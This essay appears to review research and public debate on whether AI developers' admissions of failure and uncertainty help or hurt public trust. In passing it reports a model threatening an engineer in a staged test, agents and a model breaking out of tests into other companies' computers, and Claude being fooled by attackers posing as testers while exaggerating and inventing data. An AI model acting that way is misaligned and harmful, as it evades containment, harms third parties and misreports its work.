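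One part of John's argument does apply well to AI developers. People who imagine that programmers write a model's behaviour line by line may take "we do not understand our models" as one company admitting carelessness, when it is true of the whole field. Similarly, a transcript in which a model threatens an engineer may come from a test that researchers designed to provoke threats. Readers who don't know this could be most suspicious of the developer that tests its models hardest and publishes the most results. Their distrust would be unwarranted, and it would penalise the developer for testing and publishing, which readers should want it to do.

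### Trust kept by concealment

Even where openness misleads people, concealment isn't necessarily better. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, points out that well-leading can't work if the speaker admits to doing it. It also needs an audience that already trusts the speaker, and it backfires if people find out. Scientists might have such an audience in many countries, but AI companies in the United States mostly don't.

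Barimah (2024), in *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts*, objects that the East Anglia emails are a poor example of transparency, because the scientists hadn't chosen to publish them. Barimah argues that if the scientists had explained from the start how they weighed their evidence, they would have had no damage to repair. This is probably too optimistic, since people determined to find a conspiracy can quote voluntary disclosures out of context too. But the example does show that leaks differ from explanations, and John's case against leaks is much stronger than his case against explanations.

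Figdor turns John's rule against him. John condemns wishful speaking because it treats people's beliefs as tools for some other purpose. The shepherd does that too, since he picks whatever belief will make the villagers come running. Figdor also doubts that trust is fragile because people have a false picture of science. People who see how sausages are made will still eat them if the alternative is hunger. Scientists once had similarly little competition, but they now compete with many other sources for the public's attention. Openness is one way for them to earn back the deference they used to get automatically, which AI companies never had.

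The most basic reply is that trust kept by concealment isn't warranted, since it would stay the same even if the developer's safeguards got worse. John could answer that a scientist who well-leads people leads them only to well-established claims, so the beliefs people form remain accurate. That is a good answer as long as scientists keep to the rule, but the public can't tell whether they do, because a helpful simplification and a self-serving one sound the same. When a company profits from the simplification, people need to be able to tell which kind it is.

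Moore suggests a way to deal with misunderstanding without hiding anything. Like O'Neill's independent examiners, Moore's "trust proxies" judge experts on the public's behalf, but they include legislators, journalists and campaigners, whose interests may be closer to the public's. During the AIDS epidemic, the activist group ACT UP learned enough about clinical trials to challenge how researchers ran them, and many people with less time relied on its judgement. A trust proxy could explain that an alarming transcript came from a staged test, or point out that the only evidence for this is the developer's word.

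A rival proposal is to judge experts by their results rather than their methods. Moore cites the economist Andrea Prat, who argues that fund managers do worse when clients make them explain their strategy, because they start doing what looks sensible to the client instead of what works. An AI developer could likewise favour tests that reassure outsiders over tests that find problems. But investors can wait for the yearly returns, whereas Moore notes that nobody can sensibly wait to see whether a forecast of catastrophic sea-level rise comes true. The same applies to a forecast that an AI model won't cause a disaster. Somebody has to examine the methods beforehand, and people often insist on this out of distrust. If a developer's admission leads legislators to require outside testing, the developer may lose trust at first but become more trustworthy later.

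## The arguments for discounting what developers admit

Some sceptics think an admission should change how much people trust a developer very little, though defenders and critics of candour both expect it to have an effect. These sceptics argue either that AI companies admit only what suits them, or that a company's words can't justify trust until an outsider has checked them. If companies admit only what suits them, their admissions are strategic disclosure, meaning that the company chooses the content, timing or wording to serve its own interests.

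### Criticism that sells the product

In a 2021 post, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, described critics who unintentionally help the companies they attack. He called their work "criti-hype" because it repeats a product's inflated claims and treats them as bad news. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, applies the idea to software that supposedly reads emotions or criminal tendencies from a face. One company, Faception, claims it can tell from a photograph whether someone is a terrorist. Campaigners who warn that such software will expose everyone's secrets, or who only ask the company to make it equally accurate for everyone, have accepted that it works. Sharma would rather they challenged the claim that it works at all.

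A Vice podcast extended the idea to predictions that AI will ruin us all, describing them as something people tell you "when they're selling something". In Vinsel's version, the company boasts and an outsider repeats the boast as a threat, whereas a developer that warns about its own model does both.

The objection that developers' warnings are marketing is strongest when the warnings are exaggerated, and some of them no longer are. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a warning that AI models can hack companies isn't hype, although it may still be good publicity. A warning can be true and also help the company, so a reader who dismisses every warning as marketing will dismiss some true ones.

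### Regulatory capture and share sales

Five months before he complained that AI executives were scaring the public, David Sacks accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to achieve regulatory capture, in a post quoted by Pietsch (2025) in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks uses the term to mean that Anthropic frightens the government into passing strict rules that Anthropic can easily follow but start-ups and open-source developers can't, as Kahn (2026) explains in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*.

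Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei answered more fully in his August 2026 post, saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading developers and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models.

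This is a good answer for start-ups, because an exempt company has nothing to comply with, but a weaker one for a rival just above the threshold, which would face the same rules as Anthropic with less money. Kahn grants that large firms probably find compliance easier, but points out that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them.

The charge also fits forecasts of danger better than admissions of failure. A forecast that AI will be dangerous is an argument for regulating every developer. If Anthropic admits that its own safeguards failed, that also supports regulation, but it gives legislators a reason to be especially strict with Anthropic and customers a reason to go elsewhere. A company that only wanted to capture its regulator would do better to talk about its rivals' failures.

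Other critics point to timing. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially for an initial public offering, Anthropic published a post suggesting that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its peers worldwide agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or promoting its products as so capable that they are dangerous. In The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), Gary Marcus, an academic known for criticising AI hype, said that talk of a slowdown from Anthropic and OpenAI "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing" meant to calm a public backlash.

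The accusation of doom marketing is that companies want their product to sound powerful, whereas Marcus thinks they want to sound responsible. Both accusations could be true of the same post. But if sceptics treat every alarming statement as a boast and every modest one as an attempt to placate the public, nothing a company says could count against their theory.

The companies' actions are harder to explain away, because in the same month they were encouraging customers to use more AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reported that Anthropic had raised the weekly limits on its coding tool by 50% for paying subscribers, and that OpenAI was offering businesses two free months of its own. This doesn't prove that the talk of a slowdown was insincere, because a company may want everyone to slow down and still see no point in doing so alone. But an offer to slow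 down if all rivals agree requires nothing of a company until they do, so it is poor evidence of sincerity.

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes an extensive list of extreme risks in Anthropic's share prospectus. *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (Direct Message News, 2026) explains that securities law requires a company to tell people buying its shares what could go wrong, so even executives who privately thought the risks were remote would have had reason to list them. Investors bought $81.3 billion of shares anyway, and on 19 November the price closed its first day 17% above the offer. The price doesn't show whether investors disbelieved the warnings, took them as a sign of a powerful product, or reasoned that a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they owned the shares.

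Timing alone is weak evidence, since Amodei had been giving similar warnings for years before the filing. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic's warnings had become more frequent or more dramatic as the sale approached, which someone could check by counting them.

### Admissions that flatter and admissions that don't

Much of this dispute depends on what the developer admits. A developer that says "Our model is dangerously capable" is giving a warning, but it is also advertising the product to anyone who wants a capable model. An admission like "Our monitoring missed this for months" is stronger evidence of honesty, because it has no advertising value and a company that cared only about its own interests would be much less likely to make it.

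Suppose a reader thinks a developer is equally likely to be candid or purely self-serving. Both kinds of company would willingly announce that their new model is alarmingly good at hacking, so the announcement should leave the reader's estimate at 50%. But suppose 60% of candid companies would admit that their monitoring had failed for months, and only 10% of self-serving ones would. After such an admission, the reader's estimate that the developer is candid should rise to about 86% (0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1)).

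The gain is smaller if the developer had little choice. If a victim is about to publish its own account, perhaps half of the self-serving companies would confess too, and the same admission would raise the estimate to only about 55% (0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.5)). If the law forces every company to disclose, as it does with risks in a prospectus, the reader learns almost nothing about candour, although the disclosed fact may still matter.

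An embarrassing admission can still lower trust by revealing incompetence, and a company could admit a small fault to make its larger claims more believable. Readers can therefore use the distinction to help judge a statement, but they need more than that to decide whether to trust the company that made it.

Many real admissions both flatter and damage the developer. When a developer admits that its model broke out of a test and into another company's computers, it reveals that the model is skilled and that its own containment is poor. People could therefore wonder whether Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure of such break-ins was a reason for worry or marketing. Amodei's statement that nobody understands how these models work is also hard to classify, since it neither flatters Anthropic nor hurts it much against its rivals.

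### The espionage report

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is a good test of the distinction, because a potential customer could easily read the whole account as praise for Claude. The company announced that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and succeeded against a handful. According to Anthropic, Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and the campaign included "multiple firsts" in what attackers had done with AI. Anthropic added that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defending against attacks.

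Other parts were less flattering. The attackers had fooled Claude by pretending to be security professionals running a legitimate test, and had avoided detection for long enough to launch their campaign. Claude had exaggerated its findings and occasionally made up data, although even this was partly reassuring, since Anthropic called it an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company said that it noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 but didn't say when the campaign began. Readers therefore couldn't work out how long its safeguards had failed, which is probably the least flattering number it could have given.

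Security researchers mostly complained that they couldn't check Anthropic's account. Reports on hacking usually include indicators of compromise, which are traces such as domain names or the digital fingerprints of malicious files that other organisations can search for on their own networks. Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, said that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing tools could already detect the techniques, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The technology site The Stack reported that a consultant summed it up as "90% Flex 10% Value". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models "regulated out of existence".

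Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but listed what outsiders still didn't know, including which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often humans had stepped in and how reliable Claude's output had been.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to make them public. Attackers who learn how a company traced them can change their methods, which can be a good reason to withhold such details. But security firms do publish them. The Stack pointed to a Volexity report from the previous month that described hackers using AI and included the indicators. Sharing indicators privately helps the recipients protect themselves, but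 it helps the public judge Anthropic's account only if some recipients say whether the evidence supports it.

Klein also volunteered details that made Claude sound less impressive. People had built the software that directed Claude, which he called the hardest part of the operation, and they reviewed Claude's work before it moved from finding targets to testing their defences. He estimated that the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. A company interested only in hype would be unlikely to encourage its staff to say this. Journalists made the attack sound bigger than Anthropic had. CyberScoop, for example, wrote that Anthropic claimed the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, but the company had reported about 30 targets and a handful of successes.

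In 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, wrote that the company's Opus model could find complex security flaws with very simple prompting. The researcher Sean Heelan examined the example and found that Opus had apparently invented both the flaw and the repair. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience. His claim was both flattering and alarming, and Heelan could test it because Clinton had published enough detail. Nobody could test the 80 to 90% figure in the same way, and Anthropic had much more to gain from it than from admitting that attackers had fooled its model, so readers should give the figure less weight than the admission.

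### What Americans think of the companies' motives

Many Americans already discount what AI companies propose. In its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), Verasight told 1,690 US adults that AI companies have proposed regulations for their industry, and asked which of four statements best reflected their view. The largest group, 43%, said the proposals are "primarily designed to benefit the companies" by shaping rules that "favor established players and block competition". Only 9% said they are "primarily designed to protect the public", 15% thought both motives count equally, and 33% weren't sure. The margin of error was 2.8 points.

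Almost two-thirds of people who had a view thought the companies were mainly helping themselves. Adults under 30 seemed the most suspicious, with 53% choosing that answer, compared with 39% of those aged 65 and over. Without the undecided, the figures are 71% and 64%, so about half of the gap exists because fewer young people were unsure.

The question has two weaknesses as evidence about admissions. It was about proposed rules, and someone who distrusts a company's lobbying might still believe its admission of a failure. The answer about company benefit also came with an explanation much like Sacks's, which may have made it more persuasive to people new to the subject.

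Distrust of the companies' motives did not make people reject regulation. In the same survey, 89% supported making AI companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful models, and the same share supported making them submit those models to independent reviewers before release. Verasight offered no neutral option, which probably raised both figures, but many respondents must have both suspected the companies and wanted the sort of rules that some companies say they want. Darren Jones, a British politician, took a similar position in a September letter quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He told the prime minister and the heads of two international organisations that people disagreed over whether the warnings were about "the end of humanity" or were "marketing hype" before share sales, but that "either way, governments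 must now step in".

### Claims that outsiders can check

The second argument for discounting admissions is that what a company says about itself can't warrant trust until somebody else has checked it, however honest it sounds. This argument doesn't depend on guessing the company's motives. It comes from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), whose 59 authors included Jack Clark, then at OpenAI. They pointed out that AI companies had published many ethical principles, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies followed them. They argued that airline passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the laws, institutions and technology that keep flying safe, not because of the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

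Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can judge using evidence and arguments. Almost nothing would count against "We take safety seriously," so it doesn't qualify, whereas someone with the logs could check "Our monitoring missed this attack for three months" by finding out when the attack began and when the staff noticed it. Anthropic's 80 to 90% figure could become verifiable if the company defined a tactical task and let an examiner tally who did each one.

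Their proposals include records that let investigators trace an accident, rewards for people who find flaws, and shared reports of incidents. They also recommend research into third-party auditing, in which an independent examiner gets secure access to private information and checks whether the developer's claims are accurate.

Auditors don't need to check every claim. If they choose 20 of a developer's claims at random and all 20 are true, they can be 95% confident that at least 86% of its claims are true. People then have some reason to believe claims that nobody has checked. The simplest form of the argument is therefore too strong, because a company's unverified statements can deserve some trust if its earlier statements proved true when checked, including those that were unfavourable to it.

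The best reply is that checks also depend on what the company chooses to reveal. If the developer picks the 20 claims to be checked, readers learn nothing about the rest. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors can help only if they have "sufficient information", and that some important claims can't be verified at all. An auditor can confirm that a developer described three incidents correctly and never hear about a fourth, worse one. The audit might then do harm by making people more confident in an incomplete record.

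Regulators could reduce this dependence. Brundage and colleagues describe one form of audit carried out by an independent body with government-backed powers to police and punish. Such a body might be able to demand documents instead of asking for them. Employees who can safely report concerns would help too, as would victims who keep their own logs. But a developer whose monitoring missed an attack may have no records for an auditor to read, and the first sign of trouble may be an engineer's honest remark that something looks wrong. Outsiders need checks because they can't rely on a developer's word, but they also need some honesty from the developer to know where to look.

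### Where the arguments divide

People who argue for candour, for caution or for outside checks disagree about the answers to four questions:

1. Does stating uncertainty lower trust in the speaker, or only in the claim? A reader who learns that a safety test may be unreliable could rely less on the test but think just as well of the company. John and Hyde worry that the company would lose trust too.
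2. Do people read an admitted failure as incompetence or as dishonesty? If they put it down to a lack of skill or knowledge, it is a competence failure. If they put it down to deceit or bad principles, it is an integrity failure. The same late discovery of an attack could look like either, depending on whether people think the company knew earlier.
3. Did the developer deserve the trust it lost? Only evidence about the developer's actual record can answer this.
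4. Do developers' incentives favour calibrated disclosure? If they gain more by choosing what to admit and when, people should expect flattering warnings and late confessions even from companies run by fairly honest people.

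## Experiments on stating uncertainty

John and Hyde fear that stating uncertainty lowers trust in the speaker as well as in the claim. That would harm an AI developer more than doubt about a single claim, because people who stop trusting the company will doubt its other claims too. Researchers have measured the two effects separately, mostly using official statistics, health information and climate forecasts.

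### Ranges and vague statements

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. One group read nothing more. Another also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated the number and the report's writers on scales from 1 to 7.

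The vague sentence reduced trust in the number from 4.52 to 3.51 and trust in the writers from 4.55 to 4.19. With the range, trust in the number was 4.31, a drop small enough to be due to chance, and trust in the writers was 4.58.

Three more online experiments varied the wording. In one, with 877 people, some ranges were half as wide as the original and others twice as wide, but people did not see the wider ranges as more uncertain. They may not have known whether a gap of 142,000 unemployed people was large. In another, 1,200 people read a news story in which unemployment had fallen by 116,000. One version gave a range of 17,000 to 215,000, so the fall might have been tiny, but this did not detectably reduce trust in the figure or in the civil servants responsible for it. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't even make people think the figure was less certain, so readers may barely notice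 the uncertainty when a company writes "we estimate". The last experiment used migration figures and 1,050 people chosen to match the British population. Those who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but they reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

None of these three experiments found that any wording significantly reduced trust in the source compared with stating no uncertainty. Each was too small to detect a very slight effect, so the researchers pooled all four experiments. The vague sentence lowered trust in the source by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) and trust in the number by 0.55. If we pick one person who read the vague sentence and one who read no statement of uncertainty, the second will trust the source more about 56% of the time and the number more about 65% of the time. Both figures would be 50% if the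 sentence had no effect.

The fifth experiment ran on the BBC News website in October 2019. Readers of a real article saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, to "an estimated 3.9%", or to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The 1,531 who answered a short survey trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist about equally in all three versions. This suggests that the result for ranges holds outside the laboratory, but the experiment did not test the vague sentence that had lowered trust in earlier online testing. The readers who volunteered also had unusually high trust in the statisticians, at 5.28 out of 7.

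*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison early in the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and others almost the same vague sentence as before. In a second study, 2,309 people in Britain saw the average number of daily deaths, either for the past week (about 555) or forecast for the next (about 591). The table shows how each wording changed trust, in standard deviations, compared with stating no uncertainty.

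| Experiment | Wording added | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Bles and colleagues, four online experiments | Range | −0.15 | −0.03 (could be chance) |
| | Vague sentence | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | Range | −0.11 | −0.04 (could be chance) |
| | Vague sentence | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| Kerr and colleagues, Britain | Range | +0.07 (could be chance) | No significant effect |
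| | Vague sentence | −0.25 | No significant effect |

People therefore doubt the claim more than its source. Van der Bles's group thinks this doubt about the claim is partly justified. Someone who had never considered that an unemployment figure might be wrong has good reason to rely on it a little less after learning that it might be, so that loss of trust is warranted in the sense used earlier. The smaller loss of trust in the source is harder to justify, because statisticians who admit to a margin of error are no less honest or skilled than those who leave it out.

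Neither team found that stating uncertainty raised trust in the number or in its source. Their results on the source are consistent with a wider review, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), which combined 28 studies and found no overall effect. Of the 28 studies, 23 found no effect in either direction.

Even ranges sometimes lower trust. Kerr's team cites an earlier experiment in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists in general. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* describes a Norwegian trial in which people were told how well glasses protect against COVID-19. They found the information less trustworthy when a plain-language description included a margin of error. The drop in a parallel American trial was much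 smaller and could have been due to chance.

An average effect of zero on trust can also hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes research by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic on how people respond when a government gives a range for an environmental health risk. Across their studies, between 25% and 49% of participants took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. A developer that states its uncertainty could therefore gain trust from some people and lose it from others.

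### Doubts about the evidence

Researchers call doubt about a number direct uncertainty and doubt about the quality of the evidence behind it indirect uncertainty. A range expresses only direct uncertainty, by showing how far the number might be from the truth given the evidence. Developers who say their safety tests are becoming unreliable are admitting indirect uncertainty, and people react more strongly to this than to a range.

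Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception*, showed 2,140 American adults a graphic about whether eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. In the second of their two experiments, people who saw the evidence labelled as high quality rated the information's trustworthiness at 4.68 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for those who saw it labelled as low quality and 4.48 for those who saw no label. The difference between the high-quality label and no label could have been due to chance, but the low-quality label reduced trust by a quarter of a standard deviation compared with no label. People who saw the low-quality label also thought that eye protection was less effective.

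People who saw no label responded much as if they had been told the evidence was good. This is the most important result for AI. If readers of a system card respond the same way, they will trust a weak test too much when the developer doesn't mention its weakness, even if every number in the card is accurate.

*The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports three further experiments, with 6,489 people in Britain, on how people respond when the quality of evidence is unknown. Participants read what share of people who tested positive for COVID-19 would die. In the first experiment, the figure was 8 in 100. Some participants also read that the quality of the evidence was "uncertain, because there is disagreement between experts", and others that it was uncertain "because there is a lack of data". Both groups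 trusted the figure less, and were less inclined to base decisions on it, than people who read only the figure. Across the three experiments, people treated evidence of uncertain quality much like evidence of low quality, and adding a reason for the uncertainty made no difference.

Evidence of unknown quality might turn out to be good, but people treat it as bad, perhaps because they assume that an institution with good evidence would know it was good. If they reason the same way about AI, they will probably treat a test as bad when a developer says "we can't tell how reliable this test is."

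Both sets of experiments measured only whether people trusted the information, so they can't show whether participants also thought less of the scientists who admitted the evidence was weak.

### Bounded and unbounded uncertainty

Uncertainty is bounded when the speaker states its limits, for example with a numerical range, and unbounded when the speaker gives none, as in "we do not know what else may matter". The vague sentence in the statistics experiments fell between the two, because "somewhat higher or lower" suggests a limit without specifying it.

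The best-known comparison comes from climate science. *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Howe, MacInnis and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,174 American adults. All of them read that scientists expected global warming to raise sea levels by about 4 feet over the next century. One group read only this; a second also read the worst case, a rise of 7 feet; and a third read both the worst case and the best, a rise of 1 foot. Half of the participants then read a statement about storms that included the sentence "Storm surge could make the impacts of sea level rise worse in unpredictable ways."

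According to Stanford University's *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019), giving both the best and worst cases raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points compared with giving a single estimate. Adding the storm statement, which was about things nobody could predict, apparently lowered that share by almost 13 points, leaving it 4.9 points below the share for the single estimate.

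This is the main evidence that unbounded uncertainty damages trust in the speaker, but it is weaker than it looks. Giesbrecht reports in *Striking the Right Degree of Uncertainty for Communicating Global Warming Impacts* that the storm statement had no effect on people who had read only the single estimate or only the worst case. If people simply distrusted scientists who admit that some things are unpredictable, trust should have fallen in those groups too. Along with the uncertainty, the statement also introduced a frightening new danger by describing surges as high as 20 feet that would suddenly flood cities. The researchers suspected that trust fell because the statement drew attention to the worst case.

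Other studies of unbounded statements disagree. In a 2018 experiment by Paul Han and colleagues, officials in an imaginary pandemic said of a new vaccine that "we are not sure exactly how effective it will be". *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports that people who read this trusted the officials less and were less willing to be vaccinated. But Kerr's team describes an experiment on British economic growth in which a warning that the estimate was "likely to be revised as updated information becomes available" had no effect on trust in the source. That warning gave no limits either, but it implied that the statisticians had a routine way of finding out more, which might make their ignorance easier to forgive.

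The gain of 7.9 points also needs explaining, since the experiments on statistics found no gain. Lauren Howe suggests in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* that people know forecasts are inexact. Someone who hears that tomorrow's high will be 67°F expects a temperature near that. A scientist who gives one number for sea level in a hundred years may therefore sound overconfident, whereas few people expect a range around an unemployment figure. Kerr's British study seems to count against this explanation, because ranges had much the same effect on trust for forecasts as for current figures. However, its forecast covered only the following week, and people may expect far more precision about next week than about the next century.

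### Who admits it, and to whom

In the experiments so far, the people who admitted uncertainty were mostly the ones who had produced the number, but outsiders can also point out that a finding is uncertain. *How the public evaluates media representations of uncertain science* (Ratcliff and Wicke, 2022) compared the two using a news article about a genetic discovery. According to Torres Vera's *Hitting the brakes on the hype train*, the article was adapted from a Newsweek story about genetic markers for depression. Comments in the article presented the discovery as either certain or uncertain, and were attributed either to the scientists who had made it or to scientists who had not taken part. A typical comment expressing uncertainty was that more research was needed to find out whether the markers would improve treatment.

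Overall, presenting the discovery as uncertain changed neither the scientists' perceived trustworthiness nor the article's credibility. But when the article expressed uncertainty, readers found it more credible, and the scientists more objective, if the doubts came from the people who had done the research. This modestly supports developers admitting their own ignorance, but it doesn't show that people will find them more trustworthy, because there was no equivalent overall gain in the scientists' trustworthiness.

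The audience made more difference. Readers who said they liked to know about uncertainty trusted the scientists more when the article expressed it, especially when the scientists did so themselves. Strydhorst and Landrum (2026), in *Too sure or not sure enough?*, found a similar pattern using journalism about brain scans. One version described a field full of uncertainty, while the other suggested that scientists were about to read minds. Among people who knew a lot about science, trust in the writer seemed to depend on whether the writer's level of uncertainty matched the reader's tolerance for it. The researchers treat this result as exploratory because they found it by searching the data, and it should be tested again. If it holds, a technical essay that admits ignorance could please its usual readers but alarm people who see it quoted.

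*The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) proposed that stating uncertainty reduces trust more when the evidence agrees with the audience's existing beliefs. If so, someone who thinks AI is safe might resent a developer's doubts about a reassuring test result, while someone who thinks it is dangerous might welcome them. The migration experiment found no such pattern, but it grouped people by their general attitude to immigration, which is a cruder measure than whether a particular figure confirmed their beliefs.

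*The relationship between trust and humility*, a systematic review, covers research on asking questions, which reveals that the person doesn't know something. This research treats seeming competent and seeming humble as separate ways to gain trust, and considers whether the audience already doubted the person's competence or humility. For AI companies, existing doubts about honesty may matter as much as doubts about skill. A company seen as arrogant has more to gain from sounding humble than one seen as incompetent.

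### How uncertain findings spread

An admission can affect public trust only if it reaches the public. In *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) used a language model to score how uncertain the language was in about 2.2 million Twitter (now X) posts about scientific findings. Among posts by the same person, those that sounded one standard deviation more uncertain were shared about 4% less on average, after controlling for factors such as length and emotional language. People who habitually sounded one standard deviation more uncertain than others were shared about 10% less.

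These correlations might reflect something else about the posts, so the researchers ran an experiment with 292 people. They took ten real posts and had ChatGPT write a confident and an uncertain version of each. One original post reported that a probiotic "may increase" the absorption of protein. The confident version said the study "unequivocally demonstrates" a significant increase, and the uncertain version said the study suggests the probiotic "might potentially" increase absorption. People were 0.22 standard deviations less willing to share the uncertain versions and trusted the information in them 0.39 standard deviations less.

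The confident version of the probiotic post made a stronger claim than the original but gave people no reason to think it was true, so their extra trust was a response to tone. This is a problem for developers that want to describe their evidence accurately, because a rival that overstates the same evidence could attract more readers and be believed more readily.

However, the finding probably doesn't apply to the most quotable admissions by AI executives. The language model measured hedging, such as "might" and "suggests". "No one fully understands the consequences of this" is a confident statement of ignorance, with no hedging. It may spread well for that reason, while the careful qualifications in a system card do not.

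### When later evidence contradicts the speaker

Most of these experiments measured trust immediately after people read the statement, but the argument from discovery is about trust later, after people learn the truth. Batteux's experiment tested this in November 2020, before most people knew how well the COVID-19 vaccines worked.

The researchers asked 328 people in Britain to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. In the confident version, the representative said "I can confirm that the vaccine is 60% effective" and promised that it would significantly reduce infections and allow restrictions to end. In the uncertain version, the representative said that the vaccine was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data did not allow a more precise estimate. They added that "there might be some things we don't know yet about the vaccine", but that it was the best option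 available and would hopefully reduce infections. All participants then imagined reading a week later that, according to the most reliable research, the vaccine was closer to 40% effective.

Before the bad news, people who had heard the announcement that admitted uncertainty and people who had heard the confident one trusted the representative equally. Afterwards trust fell sharply in both groups, but it fell further in the confident-announcement group, which ended up 0.34 standard deviations lower. Willingness to be vaccinated also fell further in that group, although the final difference between the groups could have been due to chance. Participants had little trust in the government to begin with, rating their trust in its handling of the pandemic at 2.13 out of 5. This makes the result more relevant to AI companies than one obtained with a well-liked speaker.

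The experiment doesn't show whether the uncertain announcement helped because of its range, its explanation, its admission that some things were unknown, or its weaker promises. The actual effectiveness of 40% was 20 points below the confident estimate but only 10 points below the bottom of the range, so people may have punished the confident representative partly for making a bigger mistake. Because the week's delay was imaginary, participants also had no time to forget the first announcement, as people often would in real life.

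Batteux and colleagues report mostly similar results from other fields. After a terrorist attack, people found intelligence forecasters more credible and less blameworthy if the forecasters had expressed uncertainty. Investors whose returns differed from a forecast trusted the forecaster less if the forecast had been too precise, but they did not withdraw their money. The wording of geological forecasts made no detectable difference after an unlikely event happened.

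These results allow a rough version of the earlier calculation about discovery. Suppose that a vague admission lowers trust in a speaker by 0.21 standard deviations, as it did in the pooled experiments on statistics, but leaves trust 0.34 higher than it would otherwise be if later evidence contradicts the claim. Admitting uncertainty then raises trust on average if the chance of contradiction is above 38% (0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 0.34)). A range lowers trust by only about 0.03, so with the same gain the threshold is roughly 8%. The exact thresholds mean little because the figures come from different topics and different people. But they suggest that a speaker who can honestly give a range should do so even when contradiction is unlikely, and that a vague admission needs a stronger reason.

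*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, offers some weaker support from real life. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of those felt that important information had been missing, including about uncertainties and harms. However, people are not always good judges of why they hold an opinion, and those who already distrusted vaccines may have been looking for a reason to justify their distrust. The next experiments, on disclosing vaccines' side effects, test this more directly.

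### "We do not understand how our models work"

None of these experiments tested a statement like Amodei's, so predictions about how people respond to it have to be inferred from messages that only partly resemble it.

The statement sets no limit on what the developer doesn't know. In this it resembles the vaccine announcement in Han's experiment and, less closely, the storm statement, both of which reduced trust in the speaker. But the developer makes the admission itself, like the geneticists who seemed more objective when they expressed their own doubts. These two features should have opposite effects on trust, and no study has combined them in a way that shows which effect is stronger. If the effects are about as large as those in the statistics experiments, trust in the company should fall slightly or not at all.

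Trust in the company's safety claims should fall further. A developer that doesn't understand how its model works has less reason to be sure that good behaviour in tests will continue elsewhere, so the admission also bears on the quality of its evidence. Schneider's participants trusted a figure less when they learned that the evidence behind it was poor or of unknown quality. People who had assumed that developers could explain their models would be right to lower their trust in a similar way.

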